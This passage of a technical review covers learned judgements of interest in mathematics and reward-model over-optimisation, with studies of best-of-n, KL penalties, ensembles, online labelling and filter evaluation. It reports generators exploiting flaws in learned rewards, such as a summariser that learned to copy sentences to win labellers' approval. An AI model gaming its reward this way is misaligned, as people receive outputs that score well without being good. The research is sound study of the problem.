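| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once a theorem has a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

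Adding later use to the other features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. A program could therefore rank a theorem without waiting to see how it is used later.

The judge was at a disadvantage because it was given only the statement, while the features also describe the proof. Gangloff added the proof to the judge's input for about 24,000 theorems. On marked results, the judge scored 0.761 and the features scored 0.748 on the same theorems, a difference within the margin of error. The judge had a clear lead only on listed theorems, 0.820 to 0.775, which Gangloff attributes to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. Combining the features with the judge still improved on the judge alone, so each captures information that the other misses.

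The fitted weights partly bear out Wolfram's suspicion. They favour familiar-looking statements, meaning those with low surprisal under a language model. When Gangloff ranked theorems by surprisal alone, the less surprising one was the listed or named theorem in about 70% of pairs. This may partly reflect fame, since the model's training data probably included many well-known theorems. But the weights also favour results that differ from earlier ones in the library, and results with long proofs, deep chains and several contributing subfields. A theorem can have these properties whether or not its topic is familiar.

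### Shared and individual weights

To find out how much the three groups have in common, Gangloff fitted them together. Each group's weights are the sum of a shared part and its own deviation, much like the population weights and personal corrections in Fan and colleagues' system. A penalty keeps the deviations small unless the data require them. He then measured how much of a group's above-chance performance survives without its deviation:

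share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

For marked results this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

These figures overstate what a developer can expect for a group with no labels, because each group's labels helped set the shared weights. In a stricter test, Gangloff trained weights on one label alone and used them to predict another. Weights trained on named theorems reached 0.706 on marked ones, which by the same formula is 73% of what marked theorems' own weights achieve. Across the six possible pairings, the share ranges from 73% to 95%. Most of the judgement still carries over, but the differences between groups are larger than they appear in the joint fit.

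He also looked for individual taste in ordinary mathematics papers, treating the results authors state in their introductions as their selections. For 500 prolific authors, he split each author's papers into two halves and used each half to estimate the author's deviation. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. Individual taste is therefore real, but correcting for it raised the AUROC on an author's other papers by only 0.008.

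### Other subfields

In Mathlib, weights fitted to one subfield predicted its selections slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields together, by 0.010 to 0.026. Separate weights were also no better across about 30 categories of ordinary papers. If algebraists and probabilists, for example, valued different things, separate weights should have predicted better.

Part of the explanation is that labels are scarce. Mathlib's 3,205 marked theorems cover 17 subfields, fewer than 200 per subfield on average, so weights fitted separately are noisy. The result shows that any difference in taste between subfields is too small to make up for that noise. The combined weights also come partly from the subfield being tested, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen in a subfield with no labels. Gangloff ran one narrower test of that case on probability, combinatorics and computability,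 where he expected the largest differences. On theorems named after a person, weights from the other subfields did as well as the subfields' own.

Converting features to percentiles within each subfield probably helps a lot here. If proofs in one subfield are typically twice as long as in another, raw lengths would mislead a model trained on one and applied to the other. Percentiles remove this difference, but computing them requires a large collection of theorems from the new subfield, although the theorems don't need labels. A program that had just invented a subject would have no such collection to compare its first theorem with.

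### Other proof libraries

Other communities built the Metamath and HOL Light libraries, using different logical systems from Mathlib's. Only five features exist in all three libraries: statement length, number of hypotheses, proof length relative to the statement, height, and the entropy of subfields. Gangloff fitted shared weights for these five features in Mathlib and applied them unchanged to the other two libraries. The table compares these weights with ones fitted to each of those libraries' own labels, using the same features.

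| Library and label | Labelled theorems | Mathlib's weights | Library's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, list of 100 famous theorems | 74 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 138 | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, cited from a textbook | 2,285 | 0.547 | 0.580 |
| Metamath, other names | 1,317 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, list of 100 famous theorems | 27 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 55 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
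| HOL Light, other names | 90 | 0.536 | 0.741 |

For famous theorems and theorems named after a person, Mathlib's weights did about as well as local ones. These rows have so few labelled theorems that each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.11, so the small differences between the columns mean little. Still, fifty-five examples are too few to fit weights reliably, and in that case weights from a larger library were at least as good, which is encouraging for anyone with few labels.

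The transfer was incomplete even here. Long proofs and deep chains predicted these selections in all three libraries, but hypotheses and subfield entropy had the opposite sign for HOL Light's list of famous theorems. Gangloff had to measure both features differently for that list, which may explain the reversal.

### Laws ranked below ordinary theorems

Mathlib's weights clearly failed on the theorems in the rows for other names. The weights ranked these theorems below ordinary ones in Metamath, with an AUROC of 0.416, and did hardly better than chance in HOL Light. Most of the Metamath examples are elementary laws, such as commutative laws, that lie close to the axioms and have short proofs, whereas the weights give higher scores to theorems with long proofs and deep chains.

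These are the same kind of law that Wolfram's rule selects in basic logic. His rule selects theorems that add information at the start of a subject, while Gangloff's weights select theorems at the end of a long development. Mathematicians name both kinds, so neither rule covers everything they single out. Metamath's own weights, using all the features available there, reached 0.691 on these laws. The features could therefore be used to recognise them, but only with labels of the right kind.

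The failure may be less serious than it appears from the figure of 0.416. Metamath has 1,317 theorems with such names, far more than there are well-known elementary laws. Many are probably versions of a commutative or closure law for a single operation, and their authors may have named them only to help readers find them.

### Ordinary mathematics papers

Gangloff next tried to predict which results in 20,144 arXiv papers from 2010 to 2018 were stated in the papers' introductions. He fitted new weights for this, so the experiment tests whether the method carries over but doesn't show whether the weights from Mathlib would.

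The method was much weaker on papers with informal proofs than on Mathlib. Features of the statement reached an AUROC of only 0.529 and features of the proof 0.626, while the language-model judge reached 0.669 from the statement alone. Adding the features raised the judge's score by 0.017. An informal proof rarely spells out every earlier result it uses, so a program can't measure height and breadth properly. The task is also harder because each main result is compared with other theorems from the same paper, whereas a main result in Mathlib is compared mostly with minor lemmas.

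A language-model judge would therefore be the better starting point for a generator that writes ordinary papers. The features are most useful when a machine produces formal proofs, in which every dependency is explicit.

### Selections made later

Many of Mathlib's labels date from long after mathematicians proved the theorems, so a model might be detecting a theorem's established reputation. To check this, Gangloff used Mathlib's edit history to reconstruct the four lists at four dates between January 2024 and July 2025. He trained weights on each old version and ranked the theorems in the library that were not yet on a list. Depending on the date, 46 to 133 of these theorems later joined one. The features ranked them above the others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge did so with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89.

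The typical later addition ranked at about the 88th percentile on the features. This is a good result statistically, but in a library of 100,000 theorems a reader would have to check about the top 12,000 to find half of the additions. Most of the additions were classical results that mathematicians had valued for decades, such as Roth's theorem. The test therefore measures how well the features predict what the curators will eventually list, which is easier than predicting which new mathematics people will value.

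A second test used citations. Later papers sometimes cite a specific result, such as "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier paper, and this shows which result their authors needed. In 4,244 papers that had both cited and uncited results, the features reached an AUROC of 0.569 and the judge 0.591. Two choices by the original authors, whether they stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma, together did better, at 0.625. Adding the features and the judge raised that by 0.025.

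These scores are low partly because the labels are noisy. Gangloff's copies of the papers lacked the settings that determine how results are numbered, so he had to infer the numbering. In a check on held-out citations, the inferred number led to a result of the right kind 64% of the time, compared with 35% for a random choice.

### Papers posted after the models' release

A language model may also recognise a paper's main theorem because it read the paper during training. Gangloff therefore tested 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the models he used. The judge scored 0.702 on these papers, compared with 0.674 on older papers from the same categories. The features scored 0.590 on the new papers and 0.526 on the older ones. Weights fitted to the older papers and applied unchanged to the new ones scored 0.587, almost the same as 0.590, despite a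 gap of more than six years.

Gangloff attributes the improvement to his sources, because his copies of the older papers were often missing files while those of the newer papers were complete. Better copies could hide a small loss from the judge not having memorised the newer papers, so the comparison between old and new is less informative. The score of 0.702 on the newer papers does not depend on that comparison. The judge could not have read these papers, and it still ranked a result from the introduction above another result from the same paper about 70% of the time.

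This is the strongest evidence that the judgement extends to new work, but the papers are new only in date. Human authors trained in the same tradition presumably wrote most of them, on subjects the server's categories already covered.

### Definitions

Weights learned on theorems barely transfer to definitions, where their AUROC was 0.522. Fitting the weights to definitions instead, with later use among the features, raised it to 0.682. Later use was the most important feature for definitions, though it had almost no weight for theorems. The language-model judge also did poorly on definitions, with an AUROC of 0.549.

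Gangloff then tested whether a definition's form predicts how useful it will become. From the 7,577 definitions in Mathlib on 1 July 2024, he tried to predict which would be among the most-used tenth in the current version. Once he accounted for how much each definition was already used, its other features did not improve the predictions. They also did not clearly help predict which definitions would gain the most use.

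This test comes closest to the case that concerns Wolfram, because a definition introduces a concept. He argues that people can't tell which new concepts they will value until they have spent time with them. The data fit that view, at least for these features. A richer description of a definition might do better, and Gangloff suggests looking for one.

### Close variants and leaked hindsight

A program that explores mathematics often produces several versions of the same theorem and has to choose one. To imitate this, Gangloff had a language model write variants of theorems that people had singled out. These included special cases, versions with weaker conclusions, more general versions and trivial changes. He kept only the variants that a computer could prove. This gave 1,467 groups, each with one real theorem and its variants, and a typical group had six candidates. He fitted new weights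 on variants of other theorems.

These weights ranked the real theorem first in 55% of groups, compared with 34% for the judge and the 21% that random choice would give. But nearly all of this success came from one type of feature, the surprisal of a statement given the text before it in the file, which reached 54% on its own.

The person who wrote that text already knew which theorem was coming and was leading up to it. The feature therefore contains information about the answer (leakage), and that information exists only because of the choice the model is meant to predict. A program choosing between its own candidates would have no such text.

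Gangloff confirmed the leak by pairing each real theorem with an ordinary lemma from the same file. When he placed both after the text before the theorem, the theorem was less surprising than the lemma in 70% of pairs. When he placed each after its own preceding text, this fell to 54%.

Without the leaking features, the weights ranked the real theorem first in only 33% of groups, and even that small advantage was misleading. Gangloff next removed the counts of a statement's arguments, which reveal how the language model had built a variant, then fitted weights on all but one type of variant and tested them on the missing type, in pairs where guessing would score 50%. The weights ranked the real theorem above a more general version 56% of the time and above a weaker one 55% of the time, but above a special case only 16% of the time. They had learned patterns in how the language model wrote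 the variants, and those patterns differed from one type to another.

Hindsight could have affected the other tests too, since contributors may have rewritten a theorem because it had become important, which would change its features. Gangloff repeated the test on later additions to the lists, using only theorems whose text had not changed since the earlier date. The features did slightly better on these, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, so rewriting does not explain their success.

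Measuring in hindsight can also hide a real effect. Mathematicians often prize results that connect distant subfields, but Gangloff's predictions did not improve when he added a measure of that distance. His measure was how rarely the library or the literature combines two subfields. People combine subfields more often after a successful connection, so the two look close by the time anyone measures the distance.

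### What remains of Wolfram's argument

Gangloff's results suggest that a model trained on existing work can also recognise work unlike it. Weights learned from one library predicted selections in others, and weights learned from older papers worked on papers written years later. His study is a single-author preprint, so the smaller differences need confirmation. He has released the data and procedures needed to check them.

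All these successes are within mathematics as people already practise it. The authors, curators and contributors share much of their training and most of the canon, so they may agree because they have learned to value the same things. Nearly all the theorems were also ones that a person had thought worth writing down. The weights failed on the variants, which were the only machine-written outputs in the study. Mishra and colleagues likewise found that language models' ratings matched people's less well on machine-written problems. A generator trained to maximise such a score could produce outputs even less like the labelled theorems.

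The results do not refute Wolfram's claim about new concepts. A better test would train a model only on text written before a subject appeared, then check whether it could identify the subject's first definitions as promising. Gangloff suggests that a program keep new definitions provisionally, try to prove results with them and judge them by their use. The program would then not have to predict their value from their form. However, a concept that helps a program prove theorems might still not interest people.

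## Using the judgement to select outputs and train generators

A test set measures how well a score ranks outputs already collected. The score can perform much worse than it did on the test set when it is used to select which outputs people see or to train a generator.

### When interesting outputs are rare

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is interesting, and a filter keeps 90% of the interesting outputs and 5% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of interesting and uninteresting outputs, the filter would be right 92.5% of the time. But 100,000 new outputs would include only 100 interesting ones. The filter would keep 90 of these and 4,995 of the 99,900 others, so fewer than 2% of the outputs it kept would be interesting.

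This still saves a lot of reading, since a reader now finds one interesting output in every 57 instead of one in every 1,000. For half of the kept outputs to be interesting, the filter could let through only about 0.09% of the uninteresting ones. A developer would struggle to confirm such a low rate, because a test on 1,000 uninteresting outputs would typically show only one mistake.

A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first filter's, it would leave 81 interesting outputs and about 250 others, so about a quarter of the remaining outputs would be interesting. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would remove nothing. Two language models trained on similar text probably share some but not all of their mistakes.

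### Choosing the highest score

A developer who can use only a few outputs usually takes those with the highest scores, which favours both good outputs and outputs that the judge overrates. Suppose an output's true value and the judge's error are independent, each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an expected score of about 4.6 but an expected value of about 2.3, because value and error contribute equally to a high score. The expected value would be about 3.2 with a perfect judge and 0 with a random choice.

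Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal errors. When value and error both average zero, it is

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

With a million outputs instead of 1,000, the best score would be about 6.9 and that output's expected value about 3.4. In this simple case, choosing from more outputs always raises the expected value, but the score overestimates it by a growing amount.

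The rule assumes that the judge's errors are equally large for all outputs. They are probably larger for outputs unlike the labelled ones, which can make a wider search harmful. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 outputs resemble the labelled examples and the other 100 do not, but true values have the same distribution in both groups. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the familiar outputs and 3 on the unfamiliar ones.

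| Group | Expected best score | Expected value of that output |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar outputs | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 unfamiliar outputs | 7.9 | 0.8 |

The highest-scoring output is almost always an unfamiliar one, so adding those 100 candidates lowers the expected value of the chosen output from 2.9 to 0.8. A search that repeatedly modifies its highest-scoring outputs makes this worse, because each round moves it towards the kinds of output the judge overrates, which are usually those with few labels to correct its scores.

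### Training a generator on the score

Training a generator to raise its score is a more thorough search of the same kind. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but the human judgement it stands for does not. Over-optimisation is hard to measure because people have to judge the outputs at every stage of training. Nobody did this for Scientific Thinker, the generator trained on predicted citations.

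Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the cost by using a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human judges. This model labelled pairs of answers to written instructions, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

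They optimised using best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself. They measured how far each method moves from the original generator using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the outputs of the new generator. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

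With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors in the small reward model reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, so doubling d from its best value loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. Independent, normally distributed errors would never make the gold score fall, so the observed decline means the reward models had errors of some other kind.

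With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not. The 2,000 threshold applies to one training method, which adjusted whole language models. Abdullahu and Grabner's much simpler photograph ranker clearly beat chance with at most 800 pairs.

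Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences in place of people's. The reinforcement-learning formula above fitted the results well. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

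### How much optimisation the labels support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true values are normal with standard deviation σ, then with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible outputs that would be relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A generator that stays close to the original cannot concentrate on rare good outputs, however many labels there are. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, so the most they can do is identify the best of those.

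The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 0.5, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.3. Moving further from the original generator helps only until K reaches about log(pM). For best-of-n, the number of candidates worth searching therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The derivation assumes that the outputs' values are independent, so comparing some outputs gives no information about the others. This leaves out generalisation, which is the reason for training a reward model, but the experiments include it. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gain that each reward model achieved still grew roughly with √(log M).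 For the smallest model, this accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth with √M. Growth with log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

These results refine the 2022 findings but share their main weakness, because a model was again used in place of people. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a generator. They leave training and tests with human preferences for later work.

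### One score for every choice

A score can also narrow what people see, even when each chosen output is good. Suppose two fields each have 5,000 theorems of equal interest, but the judge overrates one field by half a standard deviation. If a developer keeps the higher-scoring half, about 60% come from the overrated field. If the developer keeps only the top 100, about 80 come from that field. The same bias has a larger effect when selection is stricter. OMNI's judge has an even stronger effect on which tasks its agents practise.

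Asking for variety does not fully solve this, because a program needs some measure of how outputs differ. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, ran searches for varied patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which simple local rules produce shapes that can resemble living cells. Each search used one of five measures of variety, and found many different patterns by that measure but few by the others. One measure was meant to capture texture in general, but the search using it produced only vertical stripes of different widths.

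A developer can select a set number of outputs from each group, such as the ten best theorems from each field. This limits the effect of a bias towards certain fields, but doesn't correct biased rankings within a field. It also means selecting theorems from fields that may have produced nothing worth reading.

### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop training before people start to like the outputs less. A developer saves versions of the generator during training, asks people to compare their outputs with the original's, and keeps the version they like best. The reward model's score can't be used to choose the stopping point because it keeps rising. A hundred comparisons per version leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so finding the peak accurately takes many labels. Early stopping also doesn't make the reward model more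 accurate, so the gain is limited to the improvement reached at that peak.

Another approach charges the generator for moving away from its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained it on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r is the learned score of output y for prompt x, ρ is the original generator's probability of writing y, and π is the new generator's. The weight β sets the price (it is unrelated to the β in the earlier curves). If β is 0.1 and the new generator is 20 times as likely to write a certain output, the charge is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3.

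The best generator under this rule gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose two outputs were equally likely at first and their scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the other almost never appears. The penalty therefore also protects variety. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one of two reasons for using it. The other is that it keeps outputs close to those the reward model has seen.

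Gao and colleagues found the penalty less useful than this suggests. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved, not on the size of the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Distance is also a crude guide to risk. A generator could move far by changing its style harmlessly, or stay close while learning a small trick that the reward model overrates. The penalty also discourages the outputs people would value most if those are very unlike the original generator's.

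### Distrusting disagreement

The table of familiar and unfamiliar outputs suggests a more targeted remedy, which is to adjust each group's scores separately. If the developer knew the size of the errors in each group, they could apply the rule for expected value, multiplying familiar scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones by 0.1. The best familiar output would then usually have the highest adjusted score.

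An ensemble gives a rough estimate of those errors. A developer trains several reward models on different samples of the labels, or from different random starts, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that their scores may be wrong. Suppose three models score output A at 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 and output B at 1, 4 and 7. B has the higher average (4 versus 3), but A has the higher minimum (2.8 versus 1), so a developer who ranks by the minimum chooses A.

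Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one of these, Eisenstein and colleagues write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. This is to be expected, because models trained on the same labels can share a mistake, such as rewarding long proofs, and their scores will then agree. Ranking by the minimum also penalises outputs merely for being unusual, including some that a reader might have valued most.

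### Fresh labels on current outputs

None of these remedies gives the reward model new information. For that, people have to judge what the generator produces after it has changed, so that the labels cover the new kinds of output the search has reached.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human choices to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the current reward model, and new clips came from the agent's latest behaviour. The agents learned new skills, such as a backflip, from about an hour of a person's time. Christiano and colleagues report that labelling during training improved performance and stopped agents from exploiting flaws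 in the learned reward.

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two ways of collecting labels for language models. In the "offline" version, people judged only the original model's outputs. In the "online" version, they also judged new outputs throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Each version learned to summarise Reddit posts from 60,000 labels. The researchers report in their introduction that people preferred the online version's summaries 71% of the time, but the figure in their results table is 64%, and 65% for news articles. Either figure favours fresh labels, although the researchers warn that results vary considerably between training runs.

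On two easier tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, the online version won only 50% and 52% of comparisons. These tasks needed just 5,000 labels. Fresh labels probably matter less when the original outputs already cover everything the reward model has to learn.

New labels can also reinforce a fault in how labellers judge. The online summariser learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The paid labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labellers looked for copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries of a post, where chance agreement is 25%, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46%. The generator had in effect over-optimised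 for the labellers' preferences, and more labels from the same people would not have corrected this.

Continuous labelling also made it hard to detect careless workers before their answers entered the training data. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended labelling a batch, training the reward model and then the generator, and then labelling a batch of the generator's new outputs. Stiennon and colleagues followed this plan and trained their labellers closely. Their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

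Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) return to continuous labelling in a recent successor, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They update both the reward model and the generator after every 64 comparisons. They report that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. To fix this, they add a small positive constant to the usual training signal, P − ½, where P is the probability the reward model gives a response of beating its rival. They also use an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare.

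With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate a thousandfold saving at a million labels. A separate model supplied all the labels and judged the final results, so the tenfold saving shows how quickly the method learns one simulated judge's preferences. It might learn more slowly from people, who can disagree with each other or get tired.

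### Choosing what to label next

When people can judge only a few dozen outputs, the choice of outputs matters. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the outputs or pairs for which the model's predictions are least certain. Christiano and colleagues chose the clips for which their ensemble's predictions varied most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips without regard to this variation.

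A model's prediction of which output a person will prefer can be uncertain for two reasons. The model may have too little data about the outputs, which a label can fix. Or it may already estimate that the two outputs are about equally good, in which case the person's choice is close to random and another label adds little. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimization* (Simpson, Gao and Gurevych, 2020) separates these cases by estimating each output's value and how uncertain that estimate is.

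They also point out that someone looking for the best candidates doesn't need to know the exact order of the poor ones. Their preferred rule is expected improvement, which asks how much better than the current best a candidate might turn out to be, on average, counting anything worse as zero. If the estimated difference from the current best is m, with standard deviation s, and z = m/s, then

expected improvement = s × (zΦ(z) + φ(z))

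where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Suppose the current best has an estimated value of 2.

| Candidate | Estimated value | Uncertainty s | Chance of being chosen over the current best | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.2 | 42% | 0.02 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 29% | 0.23 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.01 |

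A rule that looks for the least predictable answer would choose A, although A is very unlikely to be much better than the current best. A rule based only on s would treat B and C alike. Expected improvement chooses B, which might be much better.

Simpson and colleagues tested several rules on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each question had 100 candidate answers, and an existing model supplied a first ranking. A simulated user then compared ten pairs of answers. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer was the one the original questioner had accepted.

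| Rule for choosing pairs | Apple | Cooking | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 32% | 48% | 53% |
| Random pairs | 35% | 49% | 56% |
| Least predictable answer | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| Most information gained | 30% | 37% | 47% |
| Thompson sampling | 27% | 35% | 41% |
| Expected improvement | 62% | 75% | 78% |

The information rule chooses the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about all the candidates. It avoids pairs whose answer would be close to random, but it will use comparisons to rank poor candidates. Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each candidate, takes the candidate with the highest draw, and pairs it with the one that should make the comparison most informative. It selects unlikely candidates more often than expected improvement does.

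All three of these rules did worse than making no comparisons. Simpson and colleagues explain that the rules began with poor candidates about which little was known. When a poor candidate won a comparison, its estimate rose, sometimes above those of better candidates that had not been compared. Performance recovered in longer runs, but a reader who gives only ten answers would never see that.

The large advantage of expected improvement is partly due to the design of the test. The simulated user favoured answers that shared more wording with the accepted answer, and the accepted answer was itself among the 100 candidates, so each question had one clear winner. There is rarely one clear winner when people judge what is interesting. In a second test, with 10,000 possible summaries per topic and 20 comparisons, expected improvement again did best at the top of the ranking, but Thompson sampling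 ranked the whole set better. Expected improvement can also permanently miss a good candidate if the first estimate of its value is too low and has too little uncertainty.

A reward model for training does not seem to need precise scores for bad outputs. Simpson and colleagues gave the worst summaries the same low reward, and the trained summariser improved as more summaries shared that reward, up to about 90% of them. But this experiment used the true scores to decide which summaries were bad, and a learned score must also be low for kinds of bad output that were not in its training data.

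To remedy that, the developer can sample for coverage, choosing kinds of output that have no labels yet rather than outputs that might be best. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains that a person choosing between clips can teach an agent very little if the agent shows only a narrow range of behaviour. The paper's solution was to start the agent off with human demonstrations. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most recent methods that choose which outputs to label during training instead reward the generator for exploring more widely. Coverage ignores quality, so it uses many labels on dull outputs, and it depends on a measure of similarity that may overlook the differences people care about.

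*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a new uncertainty rule and reports consistent gains over existing ones in both reward model accuracy and best-of-n selection. A sensible plan for a reader who can label only a few outputs is probably to label some promising candidates and a random sample that includes outputs the filter rejected. The random sample also helps the reader estimate what the filter missed.

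### Steering a search with a few clicks

People can also judge whole groups of outputs at once, and Etcheverry and colleagues designed their Lenia search for this. The search starts with one neural network that learns to describe all the patterns found so far. When that network stops improving, the system splits the patterns into two groups by appearance and gives each group its own network, which can learn features specific to that group. It keeps splitting groups this way, up to 11 splits in all.

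After each split, the search pauses so that a user can look at a few patterns from each group and score the groups. The system then aims more experiments at the groups with higher scores, but still aims some at the others. Within a chosen group, it looks for patterns unlike those already found.

The published test used a simulated user. One version preferred compact patterns that hold together and sometimes move, and another preferred patterns that spread without limit, such as stripes and spirals. A classifier counted the preferred patterns in each group and used the counts as scores. The user gave about six scores on each of 11 occasions, or roughly 66 scores for 5,000 experiments. In both cases, the search found a wider variety of the preferred kind than it did without guidance. A search with a single network found many compact patterns but few spreading ones.

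Sixty-six scores cover many patterns because each applies to a whole group, but scoring by group also limits what a user can express. If a group contains one fascinating pattern and hundreds of dull ones, a low score steers the search away from the fascinating one too. The boundaries between groups stay fixed once drawn, even if they don't match the distinctions the user cares about. The system also recorded only the final image of each experiment, so users had no direct way to ask for patterns that move in unusual ways.

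## Checking a learned judgement against people

To check whether a learned score still matches human judgement, a developer has to ask people to judge the scored outputs. The result depends on which outputs people see and how the developer measures agreement. With few labels, it has a large margin of error.

### Which outputs to show people

The obvious check is to show people the outputs that a filter kept and count how many they find interesting. This gives the filter's precision, the share of kept outputs that are interesting. To estimate recall, the share of all interesting outputs that the filter kept, people also have to judge outputs that the filter rejected.

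Suppose a filter keeps 100 of 10,000 outputs, and raters find 40 of the 100 interesting. They also judge a random 100 of the 9,900 rejects and find two interesting. If 2% of all the rejects are interesting, the filter missed about 198 interesting outputs, and its recall is 40/238, or about 17%. But the 2% figure is a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24% to 7%. That means 24 to 697 missed outputs, so the recall could be from about 5% to 62%. If raters judged 1,000 rejects and found 20 interesting, the range for recall would narrow to 12% to 25%.

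Rejects that scored just below the cut-off are worth sampling separately, because they show whether the cut-off is in the right place. Suppose 900 of the rejects are borderline and 9,000 scored much lower, and raters judge 100 from each group. If they find 15 interesting outputs in the borderline sample and none in the other, the estimate is 135 missed outputs, all borderline. Pooling the two samples would wrongly suggest that 7.5% of all the rejects, or about 740, are interesting. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% in the low-scoring group, which would add up to about 270 missed outputs. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from that group, so further labels should go there.

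Raters should see the kept, borderline and rejected outputs mixed together, without their scores. Someone who knows that a filter chose an output may look harder for a reason to like it.

Checking only the outputs a filter keeps can also make a bad filter look like an improvement. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell which research proposals have sound experimental designs, a filtering task similar to judging interest, though the quality being judged is different. They extracted 1,099 proposals from machine-learning papers and removed the results. They classed 641 proposals as strong and 458 as weak, based on the soundness scores that conference reviewers had given the full papers. With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved on average 91.8% of the strong proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones. When the prompt told them to reject anything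 not clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the strong proposals and 19.9% of the weak ones.

At these average rates, about 63% of the proposals approved under the ordinary prompt would be strong, compared with 72% under the strict one. Someone who looked only at approved proposals would prefer the strict prompt, although it rejects about 409 of the 641 strong ones. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every strong proposal.

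The reviewers had seen results that the models had not, so Ho and colleagues also asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals using the same text the models had been given. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers found unsound.

### What each measure hides

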